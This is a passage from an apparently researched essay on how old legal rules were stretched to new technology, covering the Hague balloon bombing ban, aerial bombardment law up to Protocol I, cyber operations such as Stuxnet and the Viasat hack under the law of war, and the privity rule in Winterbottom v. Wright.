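By the second Hague conference, in 1907, several countries had steerable airships, and a government's view of the ban depended largely on whether it had any. France led, Germany and Russia were catching up, and Britain and the United States had almost none. A press report from that August, *Hague Peace Convention*, describes the committee debate on a Belgian proposal to renew the ban. The British delegate, Lord Reay, argued that land and sea were enough for military operations and that the air should stay free. Thirty states supported renewal, five, including France and Russia, opposed it, and nine abstained. Germany supported renewal only if the vote was unanimous, so its support had no effect. Britain had changed sides since 1899, when the head of its army complained that restrictions on inventions deprived a nation of the advantages of its scientists and factories.

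The new ban was to run "for a period extending to the close of the Third Peace Conference", according to the UK Treaty Series' *International Declaration Prohibiting the Discharge of Projectiles and Explosives from Balloons* (1910). Many people expected that conference around 1914, but war broke out and it never met. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration prohibiting the discharge of projectiles and explosives from balloons* (1907) lists 27 signatories, of which 15 ratified. Britain and the United States were the only great powers among them. Because France, Germany and Russia stayed out, the non-party clause meant the ban did not apply in either world war. Ethiopia joined in August 1935, two months before Italy invaded and bombed it, but Italy was not a party either.

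In May 1942 the US War Department announced that the Declaration "is not binding and will not be observed". Lawyers still disagree about whether it is in force. Schwarzenberger (1959), in *The Law of Air Warfare and the Trend Towards Total War*, thought it reasonable to treat the ban as lapsed, because circumstances had changed fundamentally and the failed talks of 1922–1923 were as close to a third conference as there would ever be. A Red Cross note reproduced in lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899* calls the 1907 version "still formally in force". The Lieber Institute article agrees that disuse alone does not end a treaty. Ukraine has recently sent armed balloons into Russia. Neither country is a party, but the United States and China both are, so a war between those two alone might revive the ban. The article recommends that the United States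 formally withdraw.

It also suggests that the ban has never operated, because the wars since 1907 have involved states outside it. The Dutch list points to an exception, the 1965 war between India and Pakistan. Both countries had notified the Netherlands in 1950 that they had inherited Britain's obligations under the Declaration, yet their air forces bombed each other's territory, apparently without either government mentioning the ban. If two parties could break the ban without anybody noticing, it has lapsed in practice, whatever its formal status.

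### How "undefended" failed to fit the bomber

The powers that refused the ban in 1907 accepted a smaller change to Article 25 of the Hague Regulations on land warfare, which already prohibited bombarding undefended towns, villages and buildings. On a French proposal, the delegates added the words "by whatever means" to cover attacks from the air without treating aircraft differently from guns.

The term "undefended" came from siege warfare, where the test worked well because an army had no reason to shell a town it could march into. Bomber crews, however, are not trying to enter the towns they attack. A munitions town a hundred miles behind the front may have no garrison or guns, yet the enemy cannot march into it because an army supplied with its shells stands in the way. Conversely, if a few guns make a town "defended", the rule no longer protects the houses in it. In the First World War,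 British officials hesitated to put anti-aircraft guns around London, fearing that they would make the capital a lawful target.

Parks considers both this fear and the opposite hope, that a city without guns was immune, plain mistakes. To Parks, "undefended" had a single settled meaning, a place without defences that the enemy could occupy. Schwarzenberger also thought the word clear enough to apply, but he counted a place as defended if it could oppose an attack of any kind, and held that an attacker who guessed wrong acted at its own risk. Parks's reading therefore allows an attack on a munitions town without guns, because the enemy cannot occupy it, while Schwarzenberger's forbids the attack, because the town cannot resist.

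Another Hague text of 1907, the convention on naval bombardment, had a better test, based on a target's use rather than on whether anyone was guarding it. Warships could not shell undefended ports as such, but they could shell military works, arms depots, workshops useful to the enemy's forces and warships in the harbour. The commander was not responsible for unavoidable damage.

### Zeppelins, Gothas and a cargo of coffee

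German Zeppelin airships began raiding Britain in January 1915, and large Gotha aeroplanes followed in 1917. The raids killed roughly 1,400 people, while Allied raids killed some 750 Germans. Parks attributes most civilian deaths to poor navigation and aiming rather than intent. Parks says stronger defences made the problem worse by driving bombers to fly at night, when they could see even less. After the second Gotha raid on London, in July 1917, the British cabinet asked for legal advice on bombing German cities in return. The reply was that attackers had no legal duty to confine a bombardment to fortifications.

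After the war some people in Britain wanted to try German airmen. The British Air Council warned that the men would be tried by their former enemies for acts no different from those the Royal Air Force (RAF) had ordered. British crews had been instructed to start, if possible, a fire that would "reduce to ashes the whole town". The trials did not take place.

International judges ruled on the raids only in claims for compensation. In January 1916 a Zeppelin bombed Salonica, which Allied troops had occupied although Greece was still neutral, and destroyed coffee belonging to the Coenca brothers. A Greek-German tribunal accepted in 1927 that Salonica was a defended town, so Article 25 did not help the owners. It relied instead on Article 26, which required an attacking commander to do everything possible to warn the authorities before a bombardment. The judges thought this article had been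 written for land warfare but saw no reason not to apply it to aircraft. Germany argued that air raids depend on surprise. The judges answered that, if so, such raids would be generally inadmissible, since nobody could aim accurately at an unlit town from 3,000 metres at night. In 1930 the same tribunal ruled similarly for a woman whose husband had died in a raid on Bucharest.

Both rulings openly stretched a rule written for land war, and they had almost no effect. Schwarzenberger defended much of the reasoning but conceded that the scale of later bombing had made lawyers sceptical of them.

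### The 1923 draft and the promises of 1938–1939

The Washington naval conference of 1921–1922 appointed a commission of jurists to consider rules for aircraft and radio. The American judge John Bassett Moore chaired the commission, which met at The Hague from December 1922 to February 1923 with delegates from the United States, Britain, France, Italy, Japan and the Netherlands.

Their draft dropped the "undefended" test for bombing. Article 24, which the U.S. Naval Institute's *Air Bombardment Regulation* (1934) called the most significant provision, made bombing legitimate "only when directed at a military objective". This meant an object whose destruction would give the attacker a distinct military advantage, and the article limited such objects to military forces, military works, depots, important arms factories, and transport lines in military use. Away from the land fighting, the draft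 barred crews from attacking such a target if they could not hit it without bombing civilians indiscriminately. It gave them more latitude near the front.

No state ratified the draft. Parks finds little humanitarian feeling behind it. Britain feared French bombers, and the American and British navies wanted to hold back the independent air forces competing with them for money. Rules written out of self-interest can still succeed, but here the navies wrote rules that air forces would have to follow. European governments were also bombing people in their colonies, where they showed much less concern for civilians. At the Geneva disarmament conference in 1933, Britain proposed to abolish bombing except for police purposes in "outlying regions".

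*Aerial bombardment and international law* describes a later draft convention, no more successful, that went back to the word "undefended". Under that draft, any troops or anti-aircraft guns within a certain radius made a town defended.

Air raids on Guernica, Barcelona and Canton in 1937 and 1938 led governments to take up the question again. In June 1938 the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, told Parliament that international law prohibited deliberate attacks on civilians, and that airmen must aim at identifiable military objectives and take reasonable care not to hit civilians nearby. The League of Nations Assembly adopted the same principles that September. On 1 September 1939, as Germany invaded Poland, President Franklin Roosevelt asked the governments at war or close to it to promise not to bomb civilians or unfortified cities, on condition that their enemies did the same.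 Britain, France and Germany agreed.

### From military objectives to whole cities

The promises did not last a year. German aircraft bombed Warsaw heavily that month. On 14 May 1940 they destroyed the centre of Rotterdam while officers were negotiating its surrender, killing about 850 people. Because Dutch troops still held part of the city, German commanders could later say that they had attacked a "defended" place. The next day the British cabinet allowed the RAF to attack industrial targets east of the Rhine. The German raids on British cities of 1940–1941 killed more than 40,000 civilians.

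British bomber crews flew at night to avoid being shot down, but they could not reliably find factories in the dark. In August 1941 an official study of aerial photographs found that only about a third of the crews who reported attacking their target had come within five miles of it. Article 24 of the 1923 draft would have required the RAF to stop these raids, but the RAF instead chose to bomb cities, which its crews could hit. A directive of February 1942 told Bomber Command to concentrate on the morale of German civilians, above all industrial workers, while ministers went on telling Parliament that the bombers were aiming at military objectives. The raids on Hamburg in July 1943 killed perhaps 37,000 people. In Europe, American commanders kept to daylight attacks on particular targets, though often through cloud. In Japan, American bombers burned out much of Tokyo in one night in March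 1945, killing at least 80,000 people, and in August they dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

Parks doubts that these raids broke any law. He argues that customary law treated civilian deaths around a target as a misfortune of war for which the attacker was not responsible, and that the idea of weighing them against military gain did not exist before 1945. In the Lieber Institute's *Air Warfare and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the Polish lawyer Mateusz Piątkowski leaves open how much of the 1923 draft had become custom but concludes that whatever limits existed "collapsed under the pressure of total war". Parks's argument is strongest for a raid on a factory that also hit the streets around it. It is much weaker for the 1942 directive, which made the people in such streets the target, although governments that agreed with Chamberlain in 1938 had called targeting civilians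 illegal.

### No charges at Nuremberg, and a judgment in Tokyo

The charter of the Nuremberg tribunal listed the "wanton destruction of cities" among war crimes, but the prosecutors brought no charge over air raids. Telford Taylor, one of the American prosecutors, later explained that there was no basis for a case because both sides had destroyed cities, the Allies far more successfully. Admiral Dönitz's lawyer had been able to put Allied submarine warfare before the judges because the prosecution had raised the subject, but the prosecution did not raise bombing. The Tokyo tribunal did not deal with it either. During the war, however, Japan had tried eight captured American airmen over a raid of April 1942 and executed three of them. After the war, an American military commission convicted Japanese officers for the unfairness of that trial.

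The first court ruling on the legality of the atomic bombings came in a damages claim. Ryuichi Shimoda and four other victims sued the Japanese government, arguing that the United States owed them compensation and that Japan had given up their claims in the 1951 peace treaty. In its judgment of 7 December 1963, the Tokyo District Court called the 1923 draft authoritative, although no state had ratified it, and combined its test with the older one. The court held that a city was defended only if it was resisting an enemy trying to occupy it. Hiroshima and Nagasaki were far from any such enemy, so they were undefended despite their troops and anti-aircraft guns, and the United States could lawfully attack only the military objectives inside them. An atomic bomb could not be limited to those objectives because it destroyed a whole city. The judges also compared its effects with those of poison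 and gas.

The judges then dismissed the claim. They held that individuals had no right of their own under international law to sue for damages, and that the peace treaty had left them nothing they could enforce. They said relief was a matter for parliament and the cabinet, and regretted how little either had done.

*Shimoda* is a national court's judgment and binds no other state. It is a clear example of reinterpretation. The judges kept the word "undefended", gave it the siege meaning, and relied on the concept of "military objective" for the rest of their reasoning. Parks starts from the same siege meaning but reaches a different result, because he holds that a city the enemy cannot yet occupy is not "undefended".

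### What Protocol I changed

Piątkowski recalls an American army lawyer saying in 1949 that whoever first drafted an acceptable code for air warfare would earn the thanks of all nations. The Geneva Conventions of that year protected hospitals and civilians in enemy hands but contained almost nothing about bombing. A diplomatic conference finally dealt with bombing in 1977, when it adopted the First Additional Protocol after four years of work. The Protocol's rules cover any attack that may affect civilians on land, whether from the ground, the sea or the air. Its definition of "attack" now matters for cyber operations too.

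The Protocol keeps the idea of 1923 but replaces the closed list with the two-part test described earlier for merchant ships, under which a target must contribute to military action and attacking it must offer a definite advantage. An attacker in doubt about a house, school or church must presume that it is civilian. Attacks meant mainly to terrorise civilians are illegal. So is treating several clearly separate military targets in a city as one, which fairly describes the British method from 1942. As precautions, attackers must choose weapons that reduce civilian harm, call off an attack that turns out to be disproportionate, and give warning where circumstances permit. The Protocol also forbids reprisals against civilians, the excuse belligerents had used since 1914. Article 59 keeps the term "undefended" only for "non-defended localities", which must be in or near the zone where armies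 are in contact and open to occupation, the only situation the term ever suited.

Proportionality caused the most trouble. The socialist states rejected the concept at the conference, so the text refers to "excessive" harm instead. Parks thought that an American court would strike down a criminal law this vague. The vagueness is a weakness, since the Protocol contains no scale for comparing civilian deaths with the destruction of a bridge. But the Protocol does require commanders to make the comparison, which, according to Parks, the older law did not require of anyone.

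### Who stays outside, and what binds them anyway

According to Parks, Italy was the only main participant in the Second World War that had ratified the Protocol by 1988, though he seems to have overlooked China, which joined in 1983. Since then the Soviet Union, Germany, Britain, France and Japan have joined, and more than 170 states are now parties. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed but never ratified, and India, Israel, Turkey and Indonesia did not sign. President Ronald Reagan refused in 1987 to send the Protocol to the Senate. He objected to its bombing rules, but mainly to its extending the law of international wars to some liberation movements and relaxing the conditions under which guerrillas count as lawful fighters.

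Much of what the Protocol says about bombing therefore binds states that have not joined it, as customary law. The ICRC's legal casebook describes large parts of the 1923 draft as customary, including the ban on bombing anything but military objectives. The best judicial evidence is a 2005 ruling by the commission that settled claims from the 1998–2000 war between Ethiopia and Eritrea, which had not joined the Protocol. The commission applied the Protocol's definition of a military objective as custom. Though widely accepted, that definition may leave a good deal open to attack. A majority of the commission found that Ethiopia could lawfully bomb an Eritrean power station under construction, because it was meant to supply a port with a naval base.

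Some of the rules remain disputed. The United States accepts distinction and proportionality as custom but not the ban on reprisals, and Britain, when it ratified in 1998, reserved a right to respond in kind to serious and deliberate attacks on its civilians. American lawyers have also argued about which civilians count under the proportionality rule. According to the Lieber Institute's *Hays Parks and U.S. Views on Targeting Law*, the scholar Lederman reads Parks as unwilling to count people near a lawful target at all. Lederman objects that protecting those people is the rule's whole purpose. That seems right, because civilians far from any target hardly need the rule.

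### Why the rebuilding took until the 1970s

Part of the delay came from embarrassment about 1945, because governments whose own airmen had burned cities were reluctant to put in writing that this was a crime. It was easier for them to accept a treaty that applied only to future wars, and by the 1970s most of the commanders had retired.

Nuclear weapons probably mattered more. In 1956 the ICRC drafted rules on bombing that resembled the later Protocol in many ways but also banned weapons with uncontrollable effects, naming radioactive ones. Governments received the draft in 1957 and took no action on it. When the ICRC tried again in the 1970s, it left nuclear weapons out, and the United States and Britain formally stated that the new rules would not apply to them. This allowed the nuclear powers to negotiate rules for conventional bombing.

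Pressure also came from states that had not taken part in the earlier negotiations. Many were former colonies, and some had been bombed by European aircraft. By the 1960s they made up a large part of the UN General Assembly. In December 1968, during the American bombing campaigns in Vietnam, the Assembly unanimously affirmed that attacks on civilians as such were prohibited. The United States voted in favour and later treated the resolution as a statement of existing law.

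Better accuracy more likely explains why the leading air forces could later accept the rules than why states wrote them. Laser-guided bombs brought down the Thanh Hoa bridge in North Vietnam in May 1972, after years of American air attacks had failed to. But the Assembly passed its resolution before guided bombs had made much difference, and most of the states at the conference had none.

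## How have states applied the law of war to cyber operations?

Most of the First Additional Protocol's limits on bombing, including proportionality, most of the precautions and the ban on indiscriminate methods, apply only to an "attack". Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary". The delegates who adopted the Protocol in 1977 had bombs and shells in mind. A soldier who shuts down a power grid by sending it commands over a network may cause more hardship than a shell would, but has not obviously committed an act of violence.

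Lawyers usually begin with a cyber operation's effects when deciding whether it counts as an attack. *Attack (international humanitarian law)*, an entry in the online legal handbook run by NATO's Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) in Tallinn, explains that the violence may lie either in the means or in their effects. Releasing poison gas, for example, takes little force, but nobody doubts that it is an attack. Lawyers differ on which effects are violent enough. On the physical-damage reading, an operation is an attack only if its planners should expect it to kill or injure people or to damage physical objects. The loss-of-function reading adds operations that stop a system from working, though its strict version counts them only if physical parts then have to be replaced. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues that any operation that disables an object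 is an attack, whether it uses a bomb or a computer.

Some legal limits still apply to operations below the threshold. Article 57 of the Protocol requires "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations, and Article 48 sets out the duty of distinction, which requires armies to direct their operations only against military objectives. It is unclear how much Article 48 adds. *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations* (Biggio and Kastelic, 2026), a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, first explains that the duty of distinction still covers operations that are not attacks. In a later worked example, however, the target of such an operation is protected only by the duty of constant care and any special protection it may have, such as the protection of hospitals.

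### Malware that breaks machinery

In 2009 and early 2010, malware now known as Stuxnet damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It took over the controllers that set the speed of the motors and ran the centrifuges too fast and then too slowly, while showing operators recordings of normal readings. Iran removed about 1,000 machines. *The New York Times* reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had built Stuxnet together, which neither government has acknowledged.

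An operation like this is an attack under every reading, because it broke equipment, as its makers intended. The physical-damage reading also covers indirect harm that the attacker could foresee. Israel, which holds that reading, gives the example of a cyber operation that cuts the power at a military airfield and causes an aircraft to crash.

Stuxnet is a less certain case, because the law of war applies only in an armed conflict and Iran was not fighting either country at the time. Article 49 would therefore matter only if the sabotage had started a conflict, and the first Tallinn Manual, discussed below, reports that its experts disagreed on whether the damage was serious enough for that. Stuxnet's designers nevertheless seem to have considered distinction. The malware spread to roughly 100,000 computers but did its damage only where it found the particular arrangement of equipment used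 at Natanz. Richard Clarke, a former White House security official, said in 2012 that it felt as if a team of Washington lawyers had supervised it. If he was right, somebody applied the law of war, or something close to it, in secret.

### Malware that disables a system

Shortly before Russian troops crossed into Ukraine on 24 February 2022, hackers broke into KA-SAT, a satellite internet network owned by the American company Viasat. They sent its customers' modems a program called AcidRain, which erased the modems' memory and left them unable to connect. Ukrainian forces used some of these modems for command and control, and households and firms across Europe used others. Colonel Inna Zavorotko, who heads the international law division of Ukraine's defence ministry, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Cyber Operations in the Multidomain Battlespace* (2026) that nearly 9,000 subscribers of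 one French provider lost their internet connection and a German energy company lost remote contact with more than 5,800 wind turbines. Russia and Ukraine had been in an armed conflict since 2014, so the law of war already applied.

AcidRain did not physically harm the modems, so it was not an attack under the physical-damage reading, though it was under the Red Cross reading. Under the strict loss-of-function reading, the answer depends on whether the modems had to be replaced. Viasat sent out new ones, but according to the Lieber Institute's *Military Networks and Cyber Operations in the War in Ukraine*, the company later said it did this for business efficiency and that replacing them was not strictly necessary. It seems odd for the legal protection of thousands of civilians to depend on whether a company finds it cheaper to repair a modem or replace it.

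According to Biggio and Kastelic, 24 states have mentioned attack in their published positions on cyber operations. Six of them, including Israel, Denmark and Britain, hold roughly that an attack must cause physical damage. Twelve define attack more broadly, and six raise the question without answering it. The twelve differ on what else counts. France includes any operation after which equipment no longer provides its intended service, even if the loss is temporary and reversible. Japan gives the example of a medical institution that can no longer function, and Costa Rica would include ransomware that encrypts data. Most governments have not expressed a view.

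The Protocol's text supports both sides. Its definition of a military objective refers to an object's "destruction, capture or neutralization", which suggests that an attacker may neutralise a target without breaking it. But under the proportionality rule, attackers weigh only civilian deaths and injuries and damage to civilian objects. If a loss of function is not damage, a commander who incidentally disabled a civilian network would not have to count that loss. Armies have also long jammed each other's radios without treating this as an attack. This practice is perhaps compatible with the Red Cross reading, because jamming blocks a signal but leaves the radio intact. It is harder to reconcile with the French reading, since a jammed radio no longer provides its service.

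Zavorotko calls the Viasat operation a clear violation of the ban on indiscriminate attacks. That conclusion depends on one of the broader readings of "attack", which Zavorotko's own ministry has not adopted. Its internal Green Paper, a guide to international law for Ukrainian units, counts a loss of function as an attack only if it is serious enough to require replacing physical components. By that test the Viasat operation may not have been an attack, and the ban on indiscriminate attacks would not apply. Even if it was an attack, the network served the Ukrainian armed forces and was probably a military objective. A lawyer would then have to ask whether the civilian losses were excessive, and most of those were also losses of function.

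### Deleting civilian data

In December 2024 a cyberattack shut down the Ukrainian justice ministry's registers of births, marriages and property for weeks. An army that burned the same records on paper would destroy civilian objects. To apply that rule to digital records, lawyers must first decide whether data is an "object", and no treaty on the law of war mentions data.

Israel and Denmark hold that data is not an object, because an object is something visible and tangible. Their best authority is the ICRC's own 1987 commentary on the Protocol, although the ICRC itself favours protecting civilian data. But the commentary was explaining that "object" meant a thing and not an aim, and its writers were unlikely to have had computer files in mind. The argument closely resembles the one German judges accepted in the 1890s, that electric current was not a thing. The 1996 Dutch ruling that copied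 data is not a good supports Israel and Denmark less, because an owner whose data has been deleted has lost it.

On the physical-damage reading, deleting civilian data is an attack only if the operator could foresee harm to people or physical objects, as when a hospital needs the records to give patients the right drugs. The loss-of-function reading also covers deletions that stop a system from working, but it does not obviously cover wiping an archive on a server that keeps running normally. The ICRC treated the status of data as unresolved in *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations during Armed Conflicts* (2019), a position paper it submitted to two UN groups. But it argued that the law would fail in its purpose if it allowed armies to delete essential civilian data such as medical files, tax records, bank accounts and election lists.

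Only eleven states have addressed whether data is an object in their published positions. Seven say it is, two say it is not, and two want more study. Biggio and Kastelic illustrate the difference with hypothetical malware aimed at a power grid that supplies two data centres, one running military simulations and the other storing social security records. If the malware is likely to start fires in both buildings, it is an attack under either view, but only states that treat data as an object have to count the lost social security records as civilian harm. If it will merely wipe the servers, only the seven regard it as an attack, and for them it is illegal if the malware spreads through both centres without distinguishing between them.

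Calling data an object would add restrictions, but it would also make military data a lawful target. A commander who could gain a similar advantage by deleting files or by bombing the building that holds them might have to choose deletion. But the word "object" does not distinguish important data from trivial data, so a soldier who deleted a civilian's holiday photographs would be attacking a civilian object. The ICRC avoids this result by referring to "essential" data, which is sensible, but that word does not appear in the Protocol's protection of civilian objects.

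### Carrying the law over without a treaty

After the nuclear weapons opinion of 1996, few people thought a new treaty was needed before any law could apply to cyber operations. But someone had to work out the details, and private experts did so before governments. In 2007, malicious traffic overwhelmed the websites of Estonian ministries, banks and newspapers. Jensen (2018) recounts in *The Tallinn Manual 2.0* that the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) responded by hosting a group of legal experts for several years. Michael Schmitt, an American professor who had taught at the US Naval War College, directed the work.

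The first Tallinn Manual (2013) dealt mainly with war, and the second (2017) added peacetime law. The experts who drafted them adopted a rule only if they all accepted it, and recorded their disagreements in the commentary. The rule on attacks therefore contains only the physical-damage test. According to the international lawyer Rain Liivoja in the Lieber Institute's *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age* (2026), most of the experts thought that having to replace components was a form of damage, while a minority would have counted any disabling of a system. The Ukrainian Green Paper presents the replacement test as a compromise between the majority and a broader view, but Liivoja describes it as the majority view.

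The *Tallinn Manual* represents only the views of its authors, not those of NATO or any state, according to the CCDCOE's page on it. Military lawyers still consult it, largely because governments have offered so little else. *A Rule Book on the Shelf* (Efrony and Shany, 2018) examined eleven cyber operations that took place after the manual's first edition. It concluded that it was unclear whether states were ready to accept the manual's rules and that governments differed in how much they wanted legal certainty.

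A series of UN expert groups, whose members included Russia, China and the United States, adopted reports by consensus. In 2013 they agreed that international law, including the UN Charter, applies to states' use of information technology. The 2015 report listed the principles of humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction but avoided the term "international humanitarian law". The next group ended in 2017 without a report, partly because some members, Cuba most openly, feared that discussing the law of war would make war in cyberspace seem legitimate. In 2021 a new group's report named humanitarian law, adding that it applies only in armed conflict and that states should study how it applies. The report did not define an attack. The groups had taken eight years to agree on this explicit reference, whereas in 1996 the nuclear powers did not dispute that humanitarian law applied to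 nuclear weapons.

Governments also began to publish their own positions. Biggio and Kastelic count 36 national positions by the end of 2025, along with regional ones from the African Union and the European Union. Thirty-two of the national papers discuss humanitarian law. Lawyers disagree on the papers' legal weight. Liivoja considers them at least a supplementary aid to interpreting the Protocol and evidence of *opinio juris* for the parallel customary rules.

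The sharpest public disagreement over these texts concerned peacetime. The Tallinn Manual of 2017 included a rule that a state must not violate another state's sovereignty by cyber means. In May 2018 the British attorney general, Jeremy Wright, rejected this. He accepted that sovereignty is a principle underlying other rules, such as the ban on intervention, but not that it is a separate rule that a cyber operation can break. Intervention requires coercion, such as interfering with the counting of votes. On the British view, a foreign service that secretly disrupts a ministry's computers without trying to coerce the government may break no rule of international law. France, Germany, the Netherlands and the African Union all treat sovereignty as a binding rule. Countries with capable intelligence services have an obvious interest in the British view prevailing.

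The dispute matters little between two countries already at war, whose armies violate each other's sovereignty every day, but it matters for their neighbours. If sovereignty is a rule, Germany could argue that Russia violated it by cutting off the wind turbines. If it is only a principle, Germany would need another rule, and none fits well.

### How often victims call an operation illegal

Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, admitted in November 2010 that malware had caused problems with a limited number of centrifuges, and Iranian officials blamed the United States and Israel. The UN Charter's ban on force was the obvious rule to cite, but Iran apparently never formally complained to the Security Council that it had suffered an unlawful use of force.

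The Viasat operation drew a much stronger response. More than 20 governments blamed Russia, and several named its military intelligence agency, the GRU. The European Union's statement of May 2022 condemned the operation as irresponsible and contrary to what UN members expect of each other, but did not name any rule of humanitarian law. Ukrainian officials talked mostly about the operation's effects, and their accounts were inconsistent. In March 2022 one described a "huge loss in communications" at the start of the war, according to a Reuters headline listed in the CCDCOE's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*. Officials later said the operation made no tactical difference because the army had other networks ready. EuRepoC (2023), a European research project that tracks cyber incidents, called it the war's most disruptive cyber operation but also saw limited military effect. Zavorotko made a far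 more specific accusation in a 2026 article, but wrote in a personal capacity more than four years after the event.

These two cases seem typical. *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* (Rupp and Paulus, 2023) compared 164 official statements in which Australia, Germany, Japan or the United States blamed a cyber operation on another country. Every statement gave details of the operation, and some gave evidence. International commitments appeared as only one of several reasons for speaking out. The report *Improving Transparency* describes as a notable exception the 2018 accusation by five states, among them Britain and the Netherlands, that the GRU had carried out operations against targets including the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Even then, the British foreign secretary spoke broadly of Russia's disregard for international law. Georgia was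 more precise in 2020, when it accused Russia of infringing its sovereignty. In 2018 the White House called NotPetya, malware that had caused enormous commercial losses, "reckless and indiscriminate". "Indiscriminate" is a term from the law of war, but the White House did not cite that law.

Victims have practical reasons for this restraint. An accusation of illegality raises questions about the evidence, which may come from secret intelligence, and about what the government intends to do next. Many victims also run cyber operations and may not want to settle what is forbidden. *Twenty years on*, an article by Gisel, Rodenhäuser and Dörmann, notes that the United States, Britain and Australia have disclosed cyber operations against the Islamic State group, but such admissions are rare. This secrecy slows the growth of customary law, which depends on conduct that other states can see and accept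 or protest against. At Nuremberg, Dönitz's lawyer could show how the American navy had understood the submarine rules because Admiral Nimitz answered questions about its orders, whereas nobody has put such questions to the people who built Stuxnet.

### Where the discussions stood in 2026

The UN working group that had met since 2021 finished in July 2025. Its final report confirmed that humanitarian law applies in armed conflict, warned against invoking it in ways that might legitimise conflict, and did not define what counts as an attack. In December the General Assembly set up a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism, which held its first substantive session in New York in July 2026. Its mandate includes considering whether existing law has gaps and whether states need new binding obligations.

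The ICRC made modest requests of the new body. In *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026), it reported that recent cyber operations had cut off power to hundreds of thousands of people and disrupted banking, transport and water supplies. It asked governments to discuss in more depth operations that cause non-physical damage, and to consider whether the growing use of AI in cyber operations calls for additional limits.

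The ICRC has made more progress in its own forums. In October 2024 the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, in which governments take part, adopted what Gisel and Rodenhäuser call "the first humanitarian ICT resolution" (ICT is information and communication technology). It calls on warring parties to protect medical personnel, units and transports, including from cyber operations. Ghana, Luxembourg, Mexico, Switzerland and the ICRC then led consultations on a document about applying humanitarian law to cyber operations. They published a first draft on 1 April 2026 and planned to finish by the end of the year, according to *Upholding IHL protections against the risks of ICT activities in armed conflict* by Zhou (2026), an ICRC lawyer. Zhou wrote that the open questions included how to treat operations that disable systems without damaging them.

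The CCDCOE has begun work on a third Tallinn Manual and has invited experts around the world to suggest changes that reflect newer state practice. In September 2026, lawyers writing about that year's conference in Tallinn still relied on the 2017 edition. Liivoja considers broad treaty reform unrealistic for now but is more hopeful about a digital emblem, an electronic counterpart to the red cross that would mark the computer systems of protected medical units. States could adopt it through a technical annex to the Protocol, which has a simplified amendment procedure. The emblem would not extend legal protection to any new systems.

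### Stretched, reinterpreted or ignored?

States have had little difficulty stretching the old rule on "acts of violence" to cover malware that causes physical damage. They apply the phrase to code because the results look like those of a bomb, and they treat its meaning as unchanged. Liivoja notes that nobody seems to argue publicly that a cyber operation can never be an attack.

The states that count a loss of function are closer to reinterpretation. France is the clearest example, because it openly drops physical harm as the test. When the Protocol was written, a test of physical harm protected most of what civilians depended on, because an enemy usually had to damage something to stop a power station or destroy a land register. The test now protects much less, which is a persuasive reason to drop it. But the twelve states that count a loss of function are a minority, and they have not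 agreed on what the term means.

Most real cyber operations fall into the area that states have left undecided. Jeff Biller, who teaches cyber law at the US Air Force Academy, argues in the Lieber Institute's *The Law of Cyber Operations* (2026) that this suits many governments. They use cyber operations in their campaigns in ways that avoid physical destruction, and can then maintain that they have not carried out an attack. The navies of the 1940s ignored a rule whose meaning was fairly clear, whereas today's governments affirm the law but decline to explain it, though the effects may seem much the same to civilians who lose electricity or access to their bank accounts.

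Some operations come close to simply ignoring the law of war. In October 2022 the Russian hacking group Sandworm tripped circuit breakers at a Ukrainian grid operator during a wave of missile strikes on the same power system. In December 2023 a hack of Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, cut off about 24 million subscribers for two days and disabled bank terminals and relays for air-raid alerts. Zavorotko thinks the Kyivstar hack can plausibly count as an attack under the Green Paper's test, though this depends on whether the company had to replace equipment. Russia has not offered any reading of the law that would justify these operations.

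Criminal courts may eventually have to decide whether data counts as an object under the law of war. Ukraine's prosecutor general, Andriy Kostin, said in November 2023 that Ukraine was investigating Russian cyberattacks as war crimes, according to *Cyberspace as Another Front of War*, published by T4P, a Ukrainian human rights initiative. The prosecutor of the International Criminal Court issued a policy on cyber-enabled crimes in 2025. However, the court's statute forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy, the same restriction that led German judges to acquit electricity thieves. The restriction would hardly help a defendant who had broken machinery, but one who had only wiped a land register would have a serious argument that the crime does not cover data. If that argument succeeded, the states that call data an object might have to write that into a treaty.

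## How did courts fit cars, aircraft and cyberattacks into older private law?

Governments can leave the meaning of a word such as "attack" unsettled for years, because nobody can force them to decide. But when an injured driver sues a carmaker, or a company sues its insurer, the judge has to rule for one side, even if the old rule does not obviously fit. Private law, which governs disputes over contracts, property and injuries, therefore has a long written record of how judges dealt with old rules when new technology arrived.

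### A broken mail coach

On 8 August 1840 a mail coach on the route to Holyhead broke down, threw off its driver, Winterbottom, and left him lame for life. Wright had a contract with the Postmaster-General to supply the coach and keep it in repair. Other contractors supplied the horses and had hired Winterbottom. Winterbottom blamed Wright's carelessness but had no contract with him, and under the law of the time he could hardly sue his own employers.

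Wright's lawyer argued that if Winterbottom could sue, every victim of a recent railway accident at Versailles could sue the maker of the broken axle. Winterbottom's lawyer replied that anyone who supplies muskets to the government knows that soldiers will fire them, and is liable to a soldier if one bursts. He argued that whoever supplied a mail coach likewise knew that a coachman would drive it.

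In *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842), the judges of the Court of Exchequer all found for Wright. Lord Abinger, who presided, feared "an infinity of actions" by passengers and even passers-by. He also thought it unjust to reopen a contractor's accounts after the customer had accepted the work. Another judge, Alderson, thought that if the court went one step beyond the parties to the contract, it would have no reason not to go fifty. A third, Rolfe, admitted that the result was hard on the driver but warned that hard cases lead to bad law.

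Lawyers call this the privity rule, privity being the relationship between the parties to a contract. Wright had not made the coach, and Winterbottom had based his claim on Wright's promise to maintain it. Later courts nevertheless cited the case for the broader rule that a careless manufacturer was liable only to the immediate buyer. This mattered more as factories began selling through dealers, because the immediate buyer was then the dealer and not the person who would use the product.

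### From mislabelled poison to a car wheel

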